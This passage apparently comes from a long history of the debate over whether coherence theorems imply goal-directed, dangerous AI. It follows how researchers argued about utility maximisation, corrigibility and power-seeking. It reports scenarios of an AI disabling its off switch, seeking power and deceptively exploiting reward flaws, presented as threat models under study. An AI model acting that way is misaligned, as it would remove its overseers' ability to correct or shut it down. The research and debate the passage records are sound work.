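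An outcome could be the entire history of the universe. Yudkowsky's traveller, who spends $150 on taxis and ends up in the city where he started, may then prefer histories in which he goes round in a circle. On this definition no behaviour counts as incoherent, as Shah had found. An outcome could instead be a snapshot of the universe at one instant. The traveller is then back in the same state with less money, and his preferences look circular. Yudkowsky presumably had snapshots in mind, since he used the traveller as an example of incoherence. But no coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about snapshots, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that advanced AIs would.

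Many sensible goals are about what happens over time rather than the state of the world at a single moment. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to determine whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. Playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest would not satisfy him. People who keep promises or follow moral rules also care about how an outcome comes about, not just the outcome itself.

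Even if preferences are only about snapshots of the world, the traveller's choices needn't be inconsistent, because he doesn't return to San Francisco in the state he left. He is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If someone turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call her inconsistent because we ignore her memory of refusing, just as we ignore the exact pattern of static on a television. The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about either.

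Ngo concluded that to give the claim content, we would have to sort outcomes by the features that humans find important. This is reasonable, but it is not part of the theorems. He recommended that we stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use Shah's concept of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

Ngo soon lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the post's main argument, and rewrote it. The new version added two more ways to reconcile any behaviour with maximising utility. First, an agent that values all outcomes equally maximises utility whatever it does. (A commenter replied that exact ties are vanishingly rare if utilities are drawn from a continuous range, so ruling them out is only slightly arbitrary.) Second, an agent with imperfect information acts on its beliefs, which observers can't infer from its behaviour. The traveller, for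 example, might have believed that anyone who completed the circuit would receive a fortune. For any limited record of actions, some set of starting beliefs would justify them all.

Philosophers had met the same difficulty before, and Gustafsson's answer is to distinguish outcomes only by differences that a rational agent could care about. Shah later came across another proposal, which was to ask people whether they were drawing such fine distinctions. Both work fairly well for humans, who largely agree about what is worth caring about. They are harder to use in MIRI's argument because, under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine could care about almost anything. Someone who accepts that thesis can't dismiss an AI's interest in sunburn or television static as irrational.

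### Translators and other services

The twitching robot is easy to dismiss because it is useless. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, had examples of systems that people would pay for. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of services, each performing particular tasks, instead of as one agent with plans of its own.

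Drexler observed that an agent breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions only if no utility function could fit its choices. An agent that does nothing meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once also meets them, because there is no second choice to contradict the first.

A translation system is close to the last case. It takes a text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. More knowledge and reasoning power improve its translations, perhaps to a superhuman level, but don't make it inconsistent or make survival useful to it. Drexler thought such systems could also guide action. For example, a car could drive to the address its passenger chose while a very capable model predicted which manoeuvres people would disapprove of.

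He then used the orthogonality thesis against the people who usually cited it. If any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can be combined with the goal of finishing a small task in a few seconds. He also denied that a group of rational agents must behave like a single agent. There is no standard way to combine several utility functions into one, and a customer may want the services to compete, with one proposing plans and another looking for faults in them.

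This answers the complaint that nobody would build Shah's examples, since people already use translators. But it doesn't settle whether people would build only systems like these. Drexler acknowledged that someone could combine services into a powerful agent, and he took seriously the risk that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident. His report shows that coherence and very high intelligence are compatible with harmless systems, but how many systems will be harmless depends on engineering and economics.

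### Ways the claim could be false

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thought that Shah and Ngo had defined "outcome" unhelpfully. In Yudkowsky's argument, some process, such as training or a team of programmers, removes behaviour that it treats as a loss. Dai therefore proposed counting two histories as the same outcome if no such process in our world is likely to distinguish them. For example, no developer cares whether a robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-right, so the two sequences count as one outcome and no utility function can favour one over the other.

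This rules out Shah's construction but leaves Ngo's loophole, since a robot that is indifferent to everything could still twitch at random. Ngo's own objection to the repair was that once we rely on facts about which goals to expect in our world, it doesn't help much to put the argument in terms of coherence.

Dai and Shah also disagreed about what Yudkowsky was trying to prove. Shah thought Yudkowsky was arguing that intelligence implies expected utility maximisation, so the only way to influence a superintelligent AI would be through its utility function. This would rule out many approaches to safety. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had described how a powerful AI might fail to be thoroughly optimised. Shah would still have bet at even odds that his own reading was broadly right. He also thought the cruder view he attributed to Yudkowsky was common enough among LessWrong readers to need correcting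 even if Yudkowsky did not hold it.

In a follow-up post, Dai listed three ways in which sufficiently optimised agents might fail to look coherent, and attached a caveat to each:

- *Unfamiliar situations.* No training process can test an agent everywhere, so it may behave inconsistently in circumstances very unlike those it was trained for. But training on a wide enough range might produce an agent that explicitly calculates expected utilities and goes on doing so anywhere. Its values outside the familiar range could then be very hard to predict, and Dai thought humans were a good example.
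- *Expensive computation.* Drexler had suggested training AIs to use little computing power. If computation is dear, it can be cheaper to live with an inconsistency than to remove it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and developers would have to go on treating it as dear for the sake of safety. The first to stop would gain a large advantage.
- *Deliberate incoherence.* Peter Eckersley had proposed that an AI unsure about morality should hand each decision to a randomly chosen part of itself, with each part representing a different moral theory. But one part could use its turn to rebuild the whole AI to its own liking, or several could strike a bargain and merge.

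These cases are more useful to the debate than the twitching robot because they involve losses that somebody would notice. They also show that the claim has content once outcomes are defined sensibly, because it could then be wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on how developers train their systems and how fiercely they compete.

### Resources and counterfactual choices

John Wentworth made the best case that Shah's construction misses the point of the theorems. In his review of Yudkowsky's essay, he called it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as expected utility maximisation. Yudkowsky gives several examples of systems that aren't maximisers, so the theorems he has in mind must restrict which utility functions an observer may use.

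According to Wentworth, the restriction comes from resources. We assume that there is something, such as money or energy, that the system generally wants more of, at least as a means to other things. We then infer its other preferences from how it spends that resource. If it gives up energy to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same outcome using less of the resource in every possible case, it has wasted some and is not a maximiser. By this standard, the traveller who wasted $150 is not a maximiser, even if he prefers circular histories.

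A bacterium such as *E. coli* has to use energy and scarce molecules efficiently, so the theorems should make substantive predictions about how it swims in search of food. These predictions might turn out to be false, unlike a utility function produced by Shah's method, which fits any behaviour.

Shah agreed with nearly all of this. He accepted that coherence theorems can be used to infer something about how a system will act, if you assume that it values some resource and doesn't care how that resource gets used up. But he objected that people arguing for danger made this assumption without stating it. He thought Yudkowsky's Stanford talk did so, and that it had misled listeners, himself included, into believing that the risk followed from a few simple axioms. He was 98% confident that no other coherence theorem anyone showed him would change his objection.

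Wentworth himself counted the assumption among the gaps in the known theorems. He thought instrumental convergence gave good reason to expect powerful agents to value resources, but noted that this was a separate argument with some difficult steps. Using it in the case for danger is also nearly circular. Coherence was supposed to show that AIs will be maximisers, and convergence that maximisers gather resources. If the first step already assumes an AI that wants resources, it can't persuade a sceptic that the AI will want them. Independent evidence that the AI values resources can avoid this problem, for instance if a company charges its AI for computing power and trains it to spend less.

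Wentworth also raised a problem for his own side. An idealised financial market wastes nothing, yet it generally doesn't behave like a single expected utility maximiser, because its internal state affects its choices. He concluded that nobody had yet discovered the real coherence theorem, and guessed that it would describe a market of maximisers instead of a single one.

Wentworth's other reply concerned the choices an agent would make in situations it hasn't faced. We see a traveller make only one series of choices, but we can often find out what a computer program would have done in other circumstances. We could restart it three times from the same saved state and offer it a different pair of options each time. If it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking of the three fits its choices. Restarting it with different probabilities could reveal the inconsistency that Allais found.

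Shah conceded that with this kind of knowledge, expected utility maximisation is no longer an empty description. (A defender of the program could still insist that A offered alongside B is a different outcome from A offered alongside C, which is Ngo's problem again.) But he asked how the concession would help someone arguing that AI is dangerous. The argument he was attacking concerns a future system that nobody can restart and test, and about which we know only that it is intelligent. He said that at most he would change his title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI *risk*, and the post would stay much the same.

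### Which description is shorter?

In late 2019, Ronny Fernandez suggested that Shah had asked the wrong question about utility functions. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepted that some utility function fits each object in the universe, but argued that using one to predict most objects works terribly. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, or at least as something with preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world.

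Asking which move would help a chess program win is a far quicker way to predict its next move than working through its code by hand. For the twitching robot, a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is enough. A program that models the whole universe, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one whose consequences match what the robot did would be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez compared the longer program to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

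He offered two versions of the test. In one, the best model is the one most convenient for a particular person, given her time and abilities. In the other, it is the shortest program that predicts the behaviour. The length of a program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the length by no more than a fixed amount.

Systems that pass the test should also tend to seek resources and protect themselves. If the easiest way to predict a system is to imagine what one would do with its goal, the prediction will often include getting more computing power and staying switched on. This restores a link between utility maximisation and danger, but only for systems that a utility function describes efficiently.

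Shah had considered a similar definition in an earlier post and thought it was too broad. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This example counts against the version of the definition based on convenience, but barely affects the one based on the shortest program. Another commenter objected to both versions on the practical grounds that we'd have to work out how a proposed AI behaves to learn whether it fits the definition, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people.

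Shah saw no conflict with his own post. He had wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and Fernandez was doing that. The remaining step is to show that very intelligent systems will fit the definition. Fernandez believed that most systems smarter than humans would, but he left the argument for another post.

The author who had corrected Shah's construction tried to supply that argument from the limits of physics. An agent that follows a random table needs an entry for every possible history. If it makes one yes-or-no observation per second, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations after five minutes, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any AI that fits inside a computer must therefore be far more regular than a random table. This rules out one of Shah's three examples but not the other two, because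 a random number generator and a preference for the letter A take very little space to store. A compact system has to be regular in some way, but that doesn't mean it pursues a goal.

### The reviews

LessWrong's users vote each year on which older posts have held up. When Shah's post came up at the end of 2019, one of his Berkeley colleagues reviewed it favourably, although he counted himself among those alarmed about goal-directed AI. He thought Shah had proved the main claim, and wrote that the post was valuable because it restricted which arguments for alarm are valid.

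A more critical reviewer also accepted the mathematics, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. On this reading, coherence arguments show that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. The reviewer admitted that even this is of little use without further constraints, and wanted researchers to look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

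Their real disagreement was about whether people could do without goal-directed AI. The reviewer thought that defending the world against other people's dangerous AIs would require long, sophisticated plans, and that the ability to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah answered with Google Maps, the example Karnofsky had used in 2012, which plans routes without trying to gain resources. The reviewer replied that Google Maps plans inside a model its engineers gave it, whereas an AI that builds its own model of the world would find out that resources are useful. The reviewer added that if an AI's plans are too complicated for people to understand, it makes little difference whether the AI or a person carries them out.

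By then Shah had moved some way towards his critics on what kind of AI was likely to be built. When he wrote the post, he had doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to human-level AI. He now thought this more likely, and expected that such training would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems. He still stood by the post, and was rather sad that, in his view, people still needed it. Many critics had told him that it missed the point of arguments about utility maximisers. He replied that this was deliberate. He was claiming that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they are wrong.

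Some readers still disliked the title. They argued that coherence does imply some goal-direction if it includes refusing to give away unlimited money for nothing. Shah replied that he might reasonably give his money to someone more capable who shared his aims. Wentworth complained that many people had come away thinking coherence arguments seldom apply to real systems. Shah said Wentworth wasn't his intended audience, and the two found that they agreed on most of the substance.

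The most direct attack on the post came in 2026, when a commenter argued that Shah had ignored how agents become coherent. Reinforcement learning scores an AI on later outcomes, so it penalises strategies that go round in circles, and evolution does the same to animals. The commenter accepted that an AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but argued that training would eliminate it. Katja Grace had developed a related idea in 2021 in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which argued that coherence matters through the incentives it creates for agents and their makers.

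Another commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first, which needs some justification, is that outcomes are what matter to the AI. The second is that a highly competent AI of that kind will seek power. The commenter thought that training on outcomes was a perfectly good justification for the first part, and strongly expected future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first part in his writings without arguing for it. Since no theorem rules out a powerful AI that also cares about other things, the commenter thought it might still be possible to build a safe one.

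## 2021–2023: Coherence as a pressure instead of a proof

Shah had shown that a coherent agent can behave in any way, but that doesn't make every kind of behaviour equally likely. Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, thought defenders of the coherence argument could answer Shah's objection if they stopped treating the argument as a proof and used it to judge which kinds of agent are more likely.

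### Grace's argument

In a March 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Grace makes two points against Shah. First, forecasting requires probabilities, and coherence can make some behaviours far more common than others without ruling any out. Second, the utility function an observer fits to an agent's behaviour may have nothing to do with what the agent wants. An agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs. If it doesn't, the agent has a reason to change, even if the observer's utility function explains its behaviour neatly.

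Her example is a program called Assistant-Bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for evening-only access. The owner now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when she could have had the ordinary membership for $5. An observer could say that the bot enjoys agreeing to things. But if it just wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards. It can stop by making its preferences more consistent.

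To show that preferences can be more than a summary of behaviour, Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

Like Yudkowsky, Grace thought that the agent itself, its makers or its training might remove inconsistencies. She added that more coherent rivals might outcompete an inconsistent agent. She analyzed only the case of an agent that reforms itself, and expected the other cases to be similar.

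She then had to explain why becoming more coherent would make an agent more goal-directed, since Shah's twitching robot was perfectly coherent too. Her answer was that repairs tend to be small. Take an agent that is indifferent about trading a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones. It might buy a red ball for fifteen and later sell it for ten, which leaves it five blue balls short. After a repair it will probably value a red ball at about twelve blue ones. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or to want to ride a dolphin. So it goes on pursuing roughly what it pursued before, with less waste, like a company that stops rotating three chief executives who keep undoing one another's plans. (The range of prices is a gap in the agent's preferences, of the kind that critics defended in 2023.)

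Some odd preferences would survive because they don't put the agent in conflict with itself, such as always valuing red balls more highly on Tuesdays. But the agent's owner might refuse to pay $13 for a red ball on Monday, then find that the agent bought one for $15 on Tuesday. Together they could have done better, which gives the owner a reason to change the agent.

Grace didn't claim to know how strong these forces are. People still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes managed quickly what took evolution very long. Two weeks later she wrote a summary page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which lists roughly what must hold before an agent will reform itself:

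- It can detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the relations between many preferences that it can't easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the repair a priority.
- The prospect of loss makes it want to be consistent. It could instead reason that each trade was good, so losing the money must have been good as well.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

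If any of these fails, the incentive may still exist but have no effect. Grace wrote that, for all anyone knew, the pressure might often be too weak to matter.

### Does the agent have preferences to begin with?

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He thought her argument worked if you assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. He had denied only that a machine must care about something because it is superintelligent. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a large store of rules, wouldn't care about anything, and he thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

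Grace suggested separating agents that weakly have goals from agents that strongly have them. She had always taken coherence arguments to be about getting from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah was asking how anyone got from intelligence to weak goals. Once they made this distinction, they agreed. Grace pictured goal-directedness as a slope with a force pulling agents up it. The force probably vanishes at the bottom, where an agent has no goals, and nobody knew how strong it was elsewhere. She also advised Shah to change his title, because people hear "imply" as "make likely" and he was talking about logical proof, and his post now says "entail" instead.

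Their agreement leaves a gap in the case for danger that coherence arguments can't fill, though the gap may be small for some systems. If a company trains an AI to complete jobs and scores it on the results, the AI will plausibly have weak goals.

Ngo's objection to Grace was more basic. He thought her claim was unclear rather than false, because nobody knew what it meant for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser. Shah had shown that a definition based purely on behaviour fits everything. Grace had appealed to something inside the agent, but she suggested in a footnote that whether something has a preference depends on whether it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought this was another definition based on behaviour.

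He compared utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better in a certain class of games. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, so the idea is clearly related to something important. But we wouldn't learn much about human health by assuming that people have health points, and the theorems would make our ideas about health look more precise than they are.

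Another commenter thought the comparison helped Grace. In their view, it would be a huge advance to prove that doctors could choose which patients to treat first only by using something like health points, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo accepted that such a system might help doctors set priorities, but said it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. He thought that people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake as someone who tries to design a liver using health points, because they neglect the concepts, instincts and desires that goals are made of.

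This is a good objection to using utility as a theory of how minds work, but a weaker one to Grace's modest forecast. We don't need a theory of what a preference is to predict that the quarrelling couple will drive off, though it helps that we can ask them what they are arguing about.

### Ngo questions Yudkowsky

A few months later Ngo, by then a researcher at OpenAI, had the chance to raise such doubts with Yudkowsky directly. They first talked on 5 September 2021 on Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. MIRI began publishing the transcripts that November, along with conversations between other researchers. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything in them as his main argument, because he focuses on whatever the other person doubts.

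Ngo thought that people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on that understanding. An AI trained only to prove theorems, for example, might become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals about anything else. Yudkowsky considered that possible for theorems, since a computer can check a proof. But he expected that, at best, a few groups would have powerful AI for three months to two years before too many others could build one that destroys the world. One of those groups would have to use its AI to prevent that, a harder task that he didn't think a theorem-prover could do.

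For AIs that could, he expected the useful skills and the dangerous ones to overlap. In his comparison, an AI trained to drive only red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. You might manage to make it refuse, but just leaving blue cars out of its training won't make it incapable of driving them.

Ngo asked why an AI couldn't produce plans without pursuing outcomes of its own, for example by only describing what would work in hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he argued that someone could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation, and the same AI would then produce a plan for the real world. As in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, he located the danger in the search for effective plans, whether or not the system seems to want anything.

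### Plans that don't trip over themselves

Coherence came up when Ngo asked whether AIs become dangerous by reasoning explicitly about utility functions. Yudkowsky said that this might happen later, but that before then, training on difficult tasks forces the parts of a mind to stop working against one another. He described someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. In his account, if training removes such mistakes one at a time, the mind's many small parts become consistent with each other, even though no part oversees the whole.

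Yudkowsky compared this to arithmetic. Someone who reasons correctly about numbers through many steps ends with a true statement, even though no mechanism in her head checks each step against all the numbers. The conclusion is true because each step follows a rule that preserves truth. Yudkowsky thought that utility relates to action in the same way, as a perfect structure that limited minds approximate and that explains why they succeed when they do. He saw this structure even in a cat that crosses a room without tripping.

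Soares illustrated this with a laser, in which all the light is in step. He imagined forcing a language model of the time to write a detailed plan for saving the world. The plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions, and include steps that undermine each other. According to Soares, a plan works only to the extent that its steps work together, and to that extent it looks like the work of an agent with consistent preferences. He thought that ordinary training tends to produce such plans, much as it tends to produce true beliefs, though a skilled enough designer could build an exception. He also noted that the theorems don't determine which goal the plans serve.

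The image also explains why MIRI thought corrigibility was so difficult. A plan that succeeds in many circumstances has to include ways of getting back on course when something interferes. An operator who reaches for the off switch is also interfering, so a corrigible AI would have to correct for every other disturbance but let her shut it down.

Unlike the money pump, this argument doesn't need an opponent who exploits the agent, because a muddled plan fails on its own. But it supports a weaker conclusion than expected utility maximisation. A plan needs consistency only among the things it deals with, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require it across every possible pair of gambles. An engineer can have a coherent plan for a bridge and still have no settled preference between two careers for her daughter, or make Allais's inconsistent choices at a casino.

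Yudkowsky doubted that arguing would get the point across. He compared his critics to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who give up one design and return with a more complicated one. He had written *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* to teach people to see the pattern, but said it hadn't been enough, because readers needed to do more homework than he had. When he and Ngo resumed later in the month, he suggested taking an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, working out how to pump money from it or offer it money it would pass up, and repeating this a few dozen times.

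The exercise might well teach someone to spot waste, but it can't settle whether every agent that isn't a maximiser can be exploited. A student who fails to find a money pump could always conclude that she needs more practice rather than that no pump exists.

### Ngo asks for predictions

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could become vastly more capable by repeatedly improving itself. AI then advanced rapidly for years without doing so, as companies trained larger neural networks on more computers. Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky trusted elegant abstractions too much, and might be doing so again. Yudkowsky answered that his argument was still correct about AIs smart enough to improve themselves, but that he had overlooked a duller route to progress that came first. Ngo replied that forecasting from such an argument also requires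 assuming that nothing else will come first.

He then asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. A theory as deep as Yudkowsky claimed should have some surprising successes, as the theory of evolution does. Yudkowsky offered several answers:

- Evolution shaped people for running around the savannah, and the same people went to the Moon.
- People want some things more than others, think some events likelier than others, and act on the combination.
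- If a regulation stops someone who wants money from making it, he will look for a way round the regulation.
- If developers train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources among conflicting plans.

Ngo thought the first three predictions were too obvious to count for much, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. The fourth hadn't yet come true. Yudkowsky compared him to someone who dismisses evolutionary psychology because everybody already knew that people enjoy sex. He argued that only that theory specifically predicts this, and that organisms might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills. He also pointed out that we know of only two general optimisers, natural selection and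 human beings, so anyone who makes forecasts about a third, including people who expect things to go well, has to rely on a theory with few tests behind it. He added that he was less certain than he would be about thermodynamics, where he would tell the inventor of a perpetual motion machine that it can't work.

Yudkowsky was right that a lack of data doesn't favour optimism. But his first three predictions don't distinguish an expected utility maximiser from an agent that merely has goals and beliefs. Humans, for example, went to the Moon even though they choose inconsistently in Allais's experiment. Yudkowsky mentions multiplying values by probabilities, which separates expected utility from its rivals, only in his prediction about neural networks.

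In the comments, Wentworth supplied a prediction that could fail. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B, and also spend energy to turn B back into A. He predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If the cell ran both reactions at once, the values would have to satisfy

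v(B) ≥ v(A) and v(A) ≥ v(B) + v(energy)

Adding these gives v(energy) ≤ 0, which is absurd for a cell that needs energy. So the cell shouldn't run both at once, and the same reasoning covers cycles through any number of substances. Wentworth hadn't seen experimental results on this. He expected some exceptions, such as when a cell burns energy so that it can respond quickly to changes.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth could explain away any failure by saying that the cell must be doing something useful that biologists hadn't discovered. Wentworth replied that this was also a prediction, and that if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing, it would count heavily against the theory. But even a success would show only that evolution makes organisms use the resources they need efficiently, not what an AI will value.

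Ngo said afterwards that he could now explain Yudkowsky's idea about as well as Soares had. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found it more convincing than he did because Yudkowsky understood it better, or because they had different instincts about abstractions. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* set out his own position and began with a different kind of evidence. AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

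### Preferences about more than the future

In December 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had followed the conversations, tried to identify what was dangerous about the agents Yudkowsky described. In his post "Consequentialism & corrigibility", he distinguished preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences, such as those about what happens along the way. Ngo had made a similar distinction in 2019 to show that coherence is hard to define, but Byrnes wanted to use it to design a safer AI.

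He agreed with Yudkowsky that a powerful AI needs some preferences about the future, because it can't invent much without aiming at a result. But he saw no reason for it to have only those preferences. It could also judge each plan by whether humans remain in control while the AI carries it out.

The off-switch example from MIRI's work on corrigibility shows how this might help. The AI there expected 80 units of utility if it left its switch alone and 99 if it disabled it. Suppose it also gives 30 points to any plan that keeps humans in control:

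- Leave the switch alone: 80 + 30 = 110
- Disable it: 99

The AI now leaves the switch alone. No money pump works on it, because it still maximises a utility function that covers how things happen as well as how they end.

The 30 points are hard to choose. If the task were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would expect 830 points (800 + 30) from leaving the switch alone and 999 from disabling it, so it would disable it. Its designers could instead rule that no gain outweighs human control. That would violate the continuity axiom, which might not matter much in itself, but the AI would then base everything it did on the chance of humans losing control, however tiny the differences between its options. Byrnes offered his idea as a sketch, and it also depends on the AI learning a concept of human control that doesn't break down in strange situations.

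Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in his June 2022 post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives more than forty reasons to expect disaster. The post treats coherence mainly as something that makes the problem worse, because in his account the pressure towards it makes AIs more capable without improving their goals. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and the feedback corrects it, so training pushes very different systems towards the same skills of understanding and planning. But many different utility functions are stable and coherent, and no similar feedback corrects an AI that has the wrong one.

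In the same list, Yudkowsky wrote that corrigibility goes against how reasoning about consequences naturally works, and recalled that MIRI had looked for a formula that would produce it and failed to find one. Byrnes's proposal would work only if the AI's preference for human control survived as the AI became better at everything else.

### The price of becoming a maximiser

If coherence is a pressure, other pressures may outweigh it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argued that the risk of exploitation might not lead even an advanced AI to become an expected utility maximiser, because the change could leave it worse off than being exploited would.

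Suppose an AI buys supplies for a warehouse, and its preferences contain an inconsistency that a supplier could exploit. Each month there is a 2% chance that one of them will, at a cost of $5,000. Over five years the AI should expect to lose

60 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $6,000

To become a maximiser, it would have to settle on a single utility function for everything it does. Say that the computing and testing cost $40,000, and that there is a 1% chance that the new function leaves out something worth $1 million. The expected cost is

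$40,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

The AI does better to stay inconsistent. (This is itself an expected value calculation, but an agent can use one for a particular decision without using one for all of them.)

Suppose the same AI runs a hundred warehouses. Its expected loss from exploitation rises to $600,000. The computing may still cost only $40,000, but leaving something out of the utility function would do a hundred times as much damage, so the expected cost of changing is $1,040,000. The AI should stay as it is unless it can get better at working out what it values. If it cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $140,000 and the change is well worth making. A more capable AI would presumably be better at this, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that the pressure grows with capability.

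But there are easier repairs than becoming a maximiser. The AI could refuse any trade that would leave it with the same goods as before and less money. One of the commenters on Grace's essay had made the general point that a creature that keeps falling for one trick can adopt a crude fix for that trick, which leaves less pressure to change its other preferences. Bales turns Omohundro's earlier qualification about the effort of repairs into an objection, because someone who predicts that AIs will be maximisers needs to know how much effort the change would take as well as how much an AI would gain from it.

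### Arguing for danger without the theorem

Some of the people who doubted the coherence argument were still worried about AI, and they built cases that didn't need it. Ngo had published one in September 2020, a year before he talked to Yudkowsky, in a report called *AGI Safety from First Principles*. It begins with the thought that humans control the Earth because they are smarter than other animals, and that building something smarter still could make us the second most powerful species. Ngo divided this into four claims:

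1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

For the second claim, Ngo described six abilities that make a system more of an agent, instead of using expected utility, which he had criticised in 2019. A system can have each ability to varying degrees. One is awareness of itself as part of the world, and another is the ability to make long plans. A third is coherence, by which he meant only that the system is unified behind the plan it judges best. Whether an AI acquires these abilities depends on how its developers train it. A chess program needs very few of them, while an AI that runs a company would need most.

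In a later paper, Ngo and his co-authors tied the argument more closely to existing systems. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, by the blogger theviolethour, summarises the paper as a warning that a very capable AI trained with rewards might deceptively exploit flaws in those rewards, form internal goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and seek power as a means to those goals. The paper supports this with evidence from machine learning instead of theorems about preferences.

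Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most carefully itemised case of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he circulated as a draft in 2021 and released more formally in 2022. It concerns AIs with three features. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. An AI could have all three features and still violate each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms from time to time.

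Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
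| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His main reason for expecting AIs that plan is that they would be useful, which Shah and Karnofsky had also found plausible. He does rely on instrumental convergence, because he expects power to help with many objectives, but he needs it only for AIs that already plan and have objectives that go wrong in some situation they meet. To support the third premise, he has to explain why objectives would go wrong, and he points to how developers train AIs. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and an AI that does well on the measure may have learned to pursue a different objective.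 A reader could accept all six premises while rejecting every coherence theorem, and accepting the theorems wouldn't settle whether 40% is the right number for the third.

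## 2023–2024: The dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

Ngo and Carlsmith had argued for the danger of advanced AI without using any theorem about preferences. In February 2023, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, asked whether the theorem that other people relied on existed. He had looked up the mathematics that writers in the field had been citing for about fifteen years, and he reported the result in *There are no coherence theorems*.

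Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that proves the second step of the argument for danger, that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless some utility function represents its preferences. Shah had granted this step in 2018 and attacked the next one. Thornley claimed that no such theorem exists, and that people would have noticed this if they had read the theorems they cited.

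### What the cited theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as we have seen, doesn't involve losses. Thornley went through the other candidates too:

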